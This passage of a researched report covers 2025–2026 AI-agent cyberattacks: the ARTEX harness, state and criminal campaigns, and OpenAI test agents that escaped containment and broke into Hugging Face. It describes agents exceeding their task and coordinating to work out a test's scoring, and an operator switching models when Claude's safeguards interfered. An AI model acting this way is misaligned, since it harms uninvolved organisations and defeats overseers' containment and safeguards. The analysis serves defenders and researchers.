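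The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing defences already detect them. Both points are true and matter to defenders, but they don't establish how independent the agents were, because a familiar scanner can be run by a person or by an agent that chooses the next step from the results. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked the better question of which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with ordinary automation. Anthropic had published no such comparison.

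Beaumont also objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has been in their networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who dismissed the report as "90% Flex 10% Value" for the same reason. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This may have helped those partners, but the public still could not verify Anthropic's account.

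Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, were manipulating him. Anthropic's interest in the debate over regulation is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but it is not evidence that the report is false. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Klein based the attribution on the choice of targets and on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known groups, and said that he could not disclose all of the evidence.

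### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Some groups built their own harnesses, and others downloaded public ones such as PentAGI. None of the intrusions in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

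Small groups and individuals now targeted many organisations at once. One French-speaking activist tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics, including parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. A Russian-speaking thief who had earlier stolen from hotel-booking and financial platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He reused a method that had worked once, adapting it slightly for each company, and tried unsuccessfully to gain access to an unreleased Claude model.

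The most striking examples of speed involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, they went from a single stolen login token, which is used in place of a password, to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

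The criminals took that second haul after breaking into a software provider, and they used the same break-in to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They took data from thousands of customer organisations through another provider. A Russian espionage group, whose activity Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, also targeted suppliers, breaking into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined hotel guest records with data from the guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone makers. Microsoft had described the Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so this part of Anthropic's account has some outside support.

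In these cases, attackers exploited an organisation's outside ties, which the experiments on organisational models hardly tested. The cases don't show that AI discovered those ties. Anthropic doesn't say who had the idea of attacking the hotels' Wi-Fi companies, and it may well have been a person.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents examine security products and network equipment around the clock. The agents took programs apart, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. The activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites.

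Attackers had also begun to automate the checks that GTG-1002's operators did by hand. The thief's workflow tested whether each reported way in worked before adding it to the results, and the Chinese-speaking group told its agents to supply evidence for every suspected flaw. False findings hinder attackers much less when a program can detect them, but Anthropic gives no figures for how well these checks worked.

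Stolen access to AI made some attackers harder to trace. For a month, the activist used only other people's API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The computing was billed to the victim's account, and the activity at first looked like the victim's own.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

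OpenAI's reports from 2025 describe more limited uses of AI. In October, a month before the report on GTG-1002, OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and scripts. Their activity overlapped with known hacking groups and matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes apparent members of Russian-speaking criminal groups who used ChatGPT to help develop malware. In both cases, people used the model as an assistant and carried out the attacks themselves.

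OpenAI's reports may differ from Anthropic's because the companies have different products, face different attackers or chose different cases to report, and nobody outside the companies can tell which. OpenAI's October conclusion also predates the much more capable models of 2026.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it also draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims. In November 2025, the Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were misusing Google's Gemini models at every stage of their operations. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, adds that attackers mostly use AI models as other people do, for research and solving technical problems.

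Google reports that attackers used some of this research to model organisations. They asked for the detailed hierarchy of departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. This allowed them to write deceptive messages to people with administrator rights or access to sensitive data. One attacker asked for the make and model of a prominent target's computer and for photographs of the target using it. Google doesn't say how accurate the answers were, so these requests show what attackers want to know but not how well AI can provide it.

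Google also found a suspected Chinese group using agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the group's tools kept a graph of the targets' exposed systems and used it to choose its next step, much as Incalmo did in the experiments. Google does not report whether the agents gained access to either target.

In the same report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of logging in but still required a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score. It does not think Gemini was involved. No developer has published the conversations behind the exploit, so it is unclear how much of the work a person did.

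By September 2026, Google had reported a case in which attackers took over a cloud system and then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google nevertheless saw a gradual shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

### How much the attackers left to AI

The later cases show that agents can carry out long stretches of a real intrusion, which settles one part of the argument about GTG-1002. Google's findings and AISI's tests on practice networks support this without relying on Anthropic's records. They don't confirm the details of the 2025 campaign, and the 80–90% figure, the number of breaches and the role of the Chinese state still rest on Anthropic's investigation.

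Anthropic gave a number of decision points only for GTG-1002. The other entries in the table rest on the developers' descriptions and are rougher.

| Operation | Reported reach | Degree of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's phishing and malware cases | Not comparable | A person does each step |
| Chinese group in Vietnam | Telecommunications and government systems | A person does each step |
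| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | A person intervenes, and does so often |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | A person intervenes at a few decision points |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 targets | A person makes each targeting decision; some routine jobs run unattended |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several companies and thousands of their customers | A person sets only the goal for long stretches |
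| Chinese-speaking group with students | About 50 targets | A person sets only the goal for data collection, but takes part in intrusions |
| Thief who attacked AI companies | About 30 targets in four days | A person sets only the goal for some attacks on a chosen target |
| Activist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | A person sets only the goal for parts of the work |

Even in the most independent operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The group with students had 13 agents that collected military and political material on a schedule with nobody involved, but these mostly downloaded public documents and did not break into anything.

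Attacks in which AI systems acted more independently did not always do more damage. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Independence mainly lowers the cost of each attack, which makes more organisations worth attacking.

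## What investigators have found in attacks of 2026

AI developers see what their models did in an attack, while the security companies and government agencies that investigate break-ins mostly see the victim's logs of login attempts, new accounts and copied files. Occasionally these investigators also find an attacker's own server open to the internet, with the agents' messages and the stolen data still on it.

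Logs can show when an intruder took over an account and which machines the account then contacted, but they are poor evidence of who made the decisions. A person can't type 50 logins a minute, but an ordinary script can produce them as easily as an agent can. An improvised repair is a better sign of an agent. *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu, 2026) gives an example from Google's analysts, in which the attackers' software received an error message that a script was too large, shortened the script and ran it again within seconds.

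An attacker's server is much better evidence, because it may hold every instruction that a person gave. But investigators find only the servers that careless attackers leave open, and more careful attackers may work differently.

### Six hours from plan to theft

*Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the six-hour password theft that Google reported in September to the second quarter of 2026. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the attackers used an AI coding chatbot and ready-made instructions for its agents to automate scanning and password collection. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says agents also took over the cloud system where the operation began. The other two articles don't attribute the takeover to agents, and NDTV's counts the six hours from after that break-in.

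The six-hour figure measures speed and does not show how often a person stepped in. Google did not present the case as fully automated. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company's Sandra Joyce said in April that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen. The September report still described only early efforts, such as partly automated sequences of scanning and exploitation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. By then, a ready-made harness for such attacks had been public for about six weeks.

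### How ARTEX works

That harness is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in late July 2026. It was free, had a Chinese-language interface, and was meant for security teams testing systems they own or have permission to attack.

@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, gives the fullest outline of ARTEX's design. The operator defines what to attack, and an AI model called the goals model breaks the task into objectives whose completion can be checked. A planner agent reads a shared graph of everything found so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with existing attack tools and add any new machines or flaws to the graph. After each addition, the planner chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the agents reach the objective or a set limit. A reporter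 agent then writes up the confirmed flaws.

ARTEX uses AI workers for the technical steps, which Incalmo, the research harness with a similar record of the network, leaves to conventional programs. This makes ARTEX more flexible and probably less reliable. Its graph mainly covers the systems layer of an organisational model. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) notes that the agents can also map permissions in cloud systems. An operator would still need another way to find out which clerk approves payments.

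ARTEX has no AI model of its own. It works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others, including open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. When one provider's quota runs out, ARTEX can switch to another automatically. According to Infobae, Microsoft warns that no single provider's safeguards therefore limit the program, and no single provider sees all of its activity. This leaves a serious gap in the kind of evidence Anthropic used to reconstruct the GTG-1002 campaign.

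According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, ARTEX also has a dashboard where operators can follow its work and intervene. The use of ARTEX in an attack therefore doesn't establish how independent the attack was, since an operator can leave it alone for days or correct it every ten minutes.

Autumn-27 took the ARTEX code down on 8 October, after reports of its use against South Korean banks. By then others had copied it, and the security company Infrawatch has since counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. In November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to any attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

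### Ten consoles left open

The best evidence of how attackers use ARTEX comes from the security company Check Point. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point found 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had hosted it, of which 1,608 were still reachable from the internet. Ten were misconfigured and exposed their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and the steps the agents took on their own.

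Operators often set a goal and left the agents to work towards it, returning mainly to check progress, ask whether the agents had broken into a target, or change a priority. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages while working on 292 objectives, and nobody prompted them again after setting the initial goals. The campaign fits the highest of the four degrees of independence, in which a person sets only the goal. It is unclear how many of the 292 objectives a person wrote, because ARTEX itself breaks large goals into smaller ones.

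Those messages led to 230 findings, or about one for every 1,700 messages. Across the ten systems, agents exploited flaws that let them run code on victims' machines, got into databases, and obtained cloud credentials. In one case, without being told to, they identified and carried out a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches an organisation through one of its suppliers.

The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes took a success message from another program as proof that they had stolen money, when such a message may mean only that the request arrived in the correct format. A programmer can easily tell an agent to check its results, but the check has to measure the right thing. A person who looked at the receiving account would have seen at once that the money had not arrived, but nobody corrected the agents in this campaign.

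Models from DeepSeek's Flash family appeared most often on the ten systems. Three systems had American models set up, and Check Point saw safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That operator switched to more permissive Chinese models and continued the operation.

The ten systems are a small and unusual sample, well under 1% of those Check Point could reach. Their operators left their own databases unprotected, so they may also have supervised their agents less closely than a professional group would. The databases still prove that some attackers leave agents alone for long stretches, which investigators could not have established from victims' logs.

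### The South Korean banks

ARTEX became widely known through attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, another security company, attributes the attacks to a single person, who Fu reports was probably a 26-year-old from China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, CrowdStrike says the suspect used ARTEX together with Anthropic's Claude Code.

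After the theft, the suspect asked an AI model which underground marketplaces would buy South Korean data. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities and risks to the public, told Fu that only a complete beginner would need to ask that, and that ARTEX had enabled such a person to perform at the level of an elite hacker.

The first half of that inference is only partly convincing, because someone could be good at breaking into networks without knowing anyone who buys stolen data. Showing that ARTEX replaced the suspect's skill would require the instructions the suspect gave it, like those in the databases that Check Point read. Yoon is right if the instructions contained only a target and a goal, but if they corrected the agents at every obstacle, the suspect was more capable than the questions about marketplaces suggest.

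Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike makes the broader claim in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* that harnesses have "outsourced" the ability to attack, so that "you only need the intent to be successful". The cryptocurrency campaign is a clear counterexample, since its operator had the intent, the harness and a long list of break-ins but made no money. Meyers' claim is more plausible for getting into a poorly protected system than for profiting from it.

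### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers, and one of its products backs up their data. For these backups, customers had given ConnectWise's applications standing permission to sign in to their Microsoft 365 tenants, Microsoft's term for each customer's separate part of its cloud. Anyone who obtained the applications' credentials could therefore enter a customer's tenant without an employee's password.

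On 21 October, Microsoft attributed an attack through these applications to Storm-0940, a group it has tracked since 2021 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise agreed, based partly on information from Microsoft. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

Microsoft says the group used ARTEX to help it try to sign in to over 2,250 tenants, at 2,900 attempts per minute. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* points out that CyberScoop quoted the same passage with the words "to reach", which sounds more as if the attempts succeeded.

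The sentence also seems to combine two separate operations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* describes them separately. Between 10 and 14 October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures per minute, and Microsoft saw no successful login. The group used the stolen application credentials much more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or a little over 50 per minute.

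| What was counted | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the password guessing | 327, with no successful login | Microsoft |
| Tenants where the group tried to sign in | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress, by 17 October |
| Tenants among these with successful sign-ins | More than 300 | Huntress, by 17 October |
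| Tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins a day earlier | 162 | Huntress, by 16 October |

These figures rose quickly because Huntress, a security company, was still investigating when it gave them. If the group had succeeded at the same rate across all 2,250 tenants, it would have got into about 700. That is a rough guess, since the tenants Huntress could observe may not be typical. Microsoft did not publish a total, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers saw or copied any data.

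After signing in, the attackers explored the systems of some tenants, changed groups and privileged roles, and added credentials, some of them valid until 2028, so that they could return. In one tenant, Huntress saw an application add itself to the most powerful administrator role. Singh reports that ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, warned customers that restoring the service would not remove access that the attackers had already established in their systems.

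AI's contribution is less clear. Huntress noticed that the attackers had gone through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that this was "a script working from a target list". Microsoft attributes the sign-ins to AI agents. Both could be right, since an agent may have written or started the script. But this part of the attack, which reached the most organisations, needed AI least, because trying the same stolen credentials at one tenant after another requires no planning and attackers could have run such a sweep years ago.

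The password guessing also looks more like the work of an ordinary program that an agent or a person started and left running. Account lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts, and an agent that read the results before choosing its next step would have had good reason to stop long before the 151,000th failure.

AI could have made a larger difference inside the tenants, where each organisation has its own accounts and permissions. In the wider campaign, which began in September, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to some organisations' cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting them, though Microsoft says most of its attempts failed. Microsoft also says ARTEX runs a whole attack "with little needed human interaction", but this describes what the software can do and does not show how much Storm-0940's operators did themselves.

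The most valuable part of the attackers' model of their victims was the link between ConnectWise and its customers, because an application with standing access to thousands of companies' systems is a much better target than any one of those companies. Nobody has established how the group stole the credentials, or whether an agent or a person recognised their value.

Microsoft has also reported an ARTEX case that was much faster. An agent began by searching GitHub for login secrets that programmers had published by mistake, and five minutes later it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. An attack this short probably had few steps. One exposed secret can let an attacker skip most of the usual steps, and an agent that can check thousands of code repositories is likely to find one.

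### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike investigated a group it calls Vapor Panda, which has links to China and has spied on governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the group used a single ARTEX controller, running mainly on a DeepSeek model, to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days in October. The targets included several foreign ministries and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology.

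CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised. This number includes both confirmed intrusions and those the company believed, with moderate confidence, had succeeded. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed later activity at nine organisations, where the attackers installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY, tried passwords and scanned the internal network.

Entering a web server is the second of the seven stages of an attack, and for most of the 140 organisations the public evidence doesn't show that the attackers went further. They may have done so without CrowdStrike seeing it, so the nine confirmed cases are a minimum. They may also have kept their access for later use, as spies often do.

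CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". The operator told them to write web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely), extract network administrators' passwords and list which machines ran security software. In one case the operator told them to find Windows machines that were not running CrowdStrike's monitoring program.

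A person made these important decisions in the stages after the break-in. CrowdStrike describes the campaign as many simultaneous attacks "steered by a human operator", which fits the level of independence at which a person intervenes at some decision points. The agents' maps of machines and security software helped the operator decide where to go next. The targets match what an intelligence service would want, so people probably chose those too.

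Meyers told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A rate 37 times as high is strong evidence that agents entered most of the commands. We can infer little from it about how good the commands were, because an agent can run hundreds of commands on a machine with no usable weakness, as agents did on practice networks.

The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one of the intrusions, 14 times AISI's budget for a run on The Last Ones. At the rate AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, this would have cost around $17, although the group may have used a different model or mix of tokens. Fu cites researchers' estimates that an operation lasting days can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Intelligence services and many criminals could easily afford either sum.

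### The FBI alert and later cases

On 13 November, the FBI warned that several groups had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals, energy companies and others. It did not say which governments or organisations were behind the attacks. The alert repeats the figure of less than three hours from targeting to privileged access, which many news reports have attributed to the FBI. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* explains that the FBI took the figure from Microsoft, so both rely on the same data.

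Twelve days later, Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools. Four have links to China or operate from Cambodia, and two, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, are North Korean. The best known, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies in an earlier espionage campaign. Microsoft says these groups use ARTEX for parts of an attack, such as studying networks, guessing passwords and exploiting websites. The list shows how widely the tool has spread, but it is not evidence that any of the groups runs whole attacks unattended.

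There is less evidence on the most recent cases. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that the European Commission shut down two staff applications, one for personnel matters and one for medical expenses, because of an attack with ARTEX. It also reports that unknown attackers who "apparently" used ARTEX stole data from three American intelligence bodies, including the CIA. The use of ARTEX in those thefts is therefore unconfirmed, and the article also misdates ARTEX's release by a year. ABC News notes that ARTEX is now so well known that its name has become shorthand for a whole class of tools, so a report that mentions it may mean one of the others.

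Several of those others have appeared in real attacks. Google saw attackers use one called CAIRN against an American aerospace organisation. Another attacker adapted PentAGI and used it to search for weaknesses in organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Google also saw groups experimenting with CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI, and found evidence that a Chinese group was building its own framework, probably for espionage.

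AI played a more limited part in another case that Google investigated. Suspected North Korean attackers posed as recruiters to reach employees of cryptocurrency companies, and hidden watermarks confirmed that the recruiters' photographs were AI-generated. Once they had access, the attackers changed the settings of the victims' copies of Claude Code so that starting it would download a backdoor. This exploited the employees' trust in the tool, but nothing in Google's account suggests that AI agents ran the operation.

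Some attackers also steal access to AI services. Google's Mandiant investigated several break-ins in 2026 in which criminals ran AI models on a victim's cloud account. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. The criminals resell the access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. IT Brief Australia describes one intrusion in which the attacker got in with an exposed GitHub login token, switched on the victim's AI services and requested more graphics processors. Such thefts weaken one of the few practical limits on agents, which is that they need somebody willing to provide a running model.

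### The PaperCut campaign

The work of agents is easier to distinguish from that of ordinary software in a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker exploited two recently disclosed flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without logging in. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reported in September that the attacker had used hundreds of agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's Codex as the harness.

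According to NDTV, the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in just under four hours. In that time, the agents had to develop an exploit, test it and make it work on a machine the attacker did not control. Once the wider campaign started, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, or about one every two and a half seconds. That leaves hardly any time to study each victim, as one would expect if the attacker were running a finished exploit against a prepared list. The attacker probably also used AI to compile the list, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

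GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker collected login details from 280 victims, and more sensitive secrets, taken from the operating system or the central account system, from 147. TechRadar reports that the attacker went from initial access to administrator control of a victim's network within minutes. The harm is better documented here than in most of the ARTEX cases, but GreyNoise's figures do not establish how many times a person intervened.

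The campaign against PaperCut began four days after the flaws became public, which leaves little time for an organisation that installs security fixes once a month. A person had evidently decided that PaperCut was worth attacking, and the next step in automation was to choose the flaw without a person.

### What exploit_agent did

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system of this kind on 16 November. The group had found an exposed server with a framework called exploit_agent, which connected several agents to both commercial and locally run AI models. The framework continuously monitored popular web applications for security fixes. When a fix appeared, the framework compared the code before and after it to find the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit, all without human involvement.

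Help Net Security quotes Google's claim that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The claim covers only discovery and exploitation, not other stages of an attack. The flaws were n-days, so the agents could use the published fixes as a guide.

The server also held stolen data, most of which appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the access codes for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Google did not name a group or a country. Anyone can write comments in Russian, so they are weak evidence of who ran the server.

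The word "pilot" suggests a trial, but how well it went is unknown. NDTV notes that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that any exploit from the framework led to the data theft. An exploit that is written and run automatically may not work, and an automatic system could keep producing failures without anyone noticing. After the PHP fixes of 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them probably AI-generated, and did nothing.

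### Was it the first fully autonomous attack?

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, claims much more than Google did. He writes that AI ran the whole attack, with no person involved "at any stage of the intrusion". TechRadar also calls it the first fully autonomous cyberattack in its headline. The evidence that AI acted without human involvement varies greatly between stages of the attack.

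| Stage | What Google found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Signs of interest in certain French websites | Whether a person selected them |
| Finding the flaw and writing the exploit | Agents did both without a person | How many exploits worked |
| Breaking in | The framework ran its exploits automatically | Whether this caused the known thefts |
| Securing the foothold | Scripts that install web shells and remove those of rival attackers | Whether a person or an agent ran them |
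| Exploring the network and gaining more access | Scripts for mapping internal systems and guessing passwords | Whether a person or an agent ran them |
| Taking data | Stolen data on the server | Who selected and copied it |

The interest in particular French industries suggests that someone chose them, because a system that only followed new security fixes would hit websites in every country and industry. The operator may have given the agents a list of sites once and let them do everything else. The scripts for the later stages could also have started automatically after each break-in. This would come close to Otto's description, but Google's published findings don't establish it.

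Google's forecast in the same report also contradicts the headlines. The company expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google's analysts wrote that operations would move further towards "fully agentic intrusions", which suggests that none had happened yet.

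Google is partly responsible for the confusion. It announced the findings in a short company blog post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also recommended its own defensive products. NDTV rightly observes that this commercial interest does not invalidate the research. Because of that interest, however, the threat report's wording is a better guide to the findings than the blog post's title.

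The word "first" is also doubtful. Check Point published its findings about ARTEX on 5 November, 11 days before Google's report. It confirmed from the database that agents in the cryptocurrency campaign had looked for flaws, exploited them and tried to steal money without further prompts. That is stronger evidence of a long attack without human direction than a set of scripts on a server. The campaign stole nothing, which may be why nobody called it a milestone.

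Part of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. If it means only that no person acts between the launch and the damage, the computer worms of the 1980s qualify. Unlike those worms, exploit_agent did not need anyone to write the exploit in advance. Under a stricter definition, in which AI also selects the victims, decides what is worth taking and finds a use for it, neither exploit_agent nor any of the ARTEX campaigns is known to qualify.

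### Speed and noise

Attackers using these frameworks have given up stealth for speed. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, according to Help Net Security, and its bursts of varied requests and immediate retries stand out in logs. Google and, on 24 November, the NCSC reached the same conclusion about such tools in general. This agrees with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection than its predecessor. Google and the NCSC expect future frameworks to be harder to detect.

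Defenders can also use the agents' tendency to investigate nearly everything they find. @IT reports that Microsoft saw less attack traffic and got more accurate alarms when it placed decoys on networks. Some decoys stopped agents by giving them false evidence that they had succeeded. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign had made much the same mistake without any decoys.

Investigators have found that AI-run attacks are noisy, partly because the attacks they detect are the ones that set off alarms or whose operators carelessly leave a server open. If another group has built a slow, quiet framework on a private open-weight model, its attacks would appear in the logs as ordinary intrusions, or not at all. The cases of 2026 therefore show how much some attackers already leave to agents, but not whether the most capable attackers work the same way.

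## Test agents that reached real systems without being told to

In several accidents in 2026, developers and evaluators gave agents a task in what they believed was a closed test, and some of the agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Nobody chose these victims or corrected the agents along the way, so the accidents show how far agents can get on real networks when people set only the task. This is harder to judge after a deliberate attack, because investigators have to work out how much the attacker did and how much the agents did. The accidents were not misuse, and they do not show how often criminals succeed.

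### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in to part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know who was running the agents or which AI model they used. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

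OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark for writing exploits, and had launched tens of thousands of agents since 7 July. The containment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another failed. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

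OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack.

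| July 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8th, evening | An agent with an impossible task sets up the main message board |
| 9th, morning | It passes its notes to an agent with a larger budget, which starts assigning work to others |
| 10th, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11th, early morning | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to release internal files |
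| 11th, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 12th, early morning | Agents gain administrator-level access to further systems; many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13th | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

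The agents gained initial access to a working company's network, obtained privileged access, moved laterally and stole data. OpenAI calls such production environments "hardened", which may be too generous here. The agents got in through Hugging Face's processing of files that strangers upload, an opening that most companies don't offer outsiders.

### What the agents were trying to find out

The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a technical account in which Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

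Their explanation fits the circumstances better. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Trying to steal solutions to those tasks would not help if no solutions exist. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also worked out how to calculate the secret strings that counted as proof of success. They did not simply submit the strings, because they expected the scorer to check the record of each run and reject any string obtained improperly.

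OpenAI's scorer did no such check. The agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks, but hundreds of them attacked a company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. One coordinating agent also sent others to find out whether Hugging Face's systems supplied the software used in the test, and they found no connection. Agents can evidently do days of skilled work based on a false assumption that none of them tests. A criminal whose agents did this would waste money, but the victim would still have to rebuild its servers.

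The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand still took part. They reasoned that the attack would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This may be why the damage was limited, even though the agents had enough access to do much more harm.

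### How the agents divided the work

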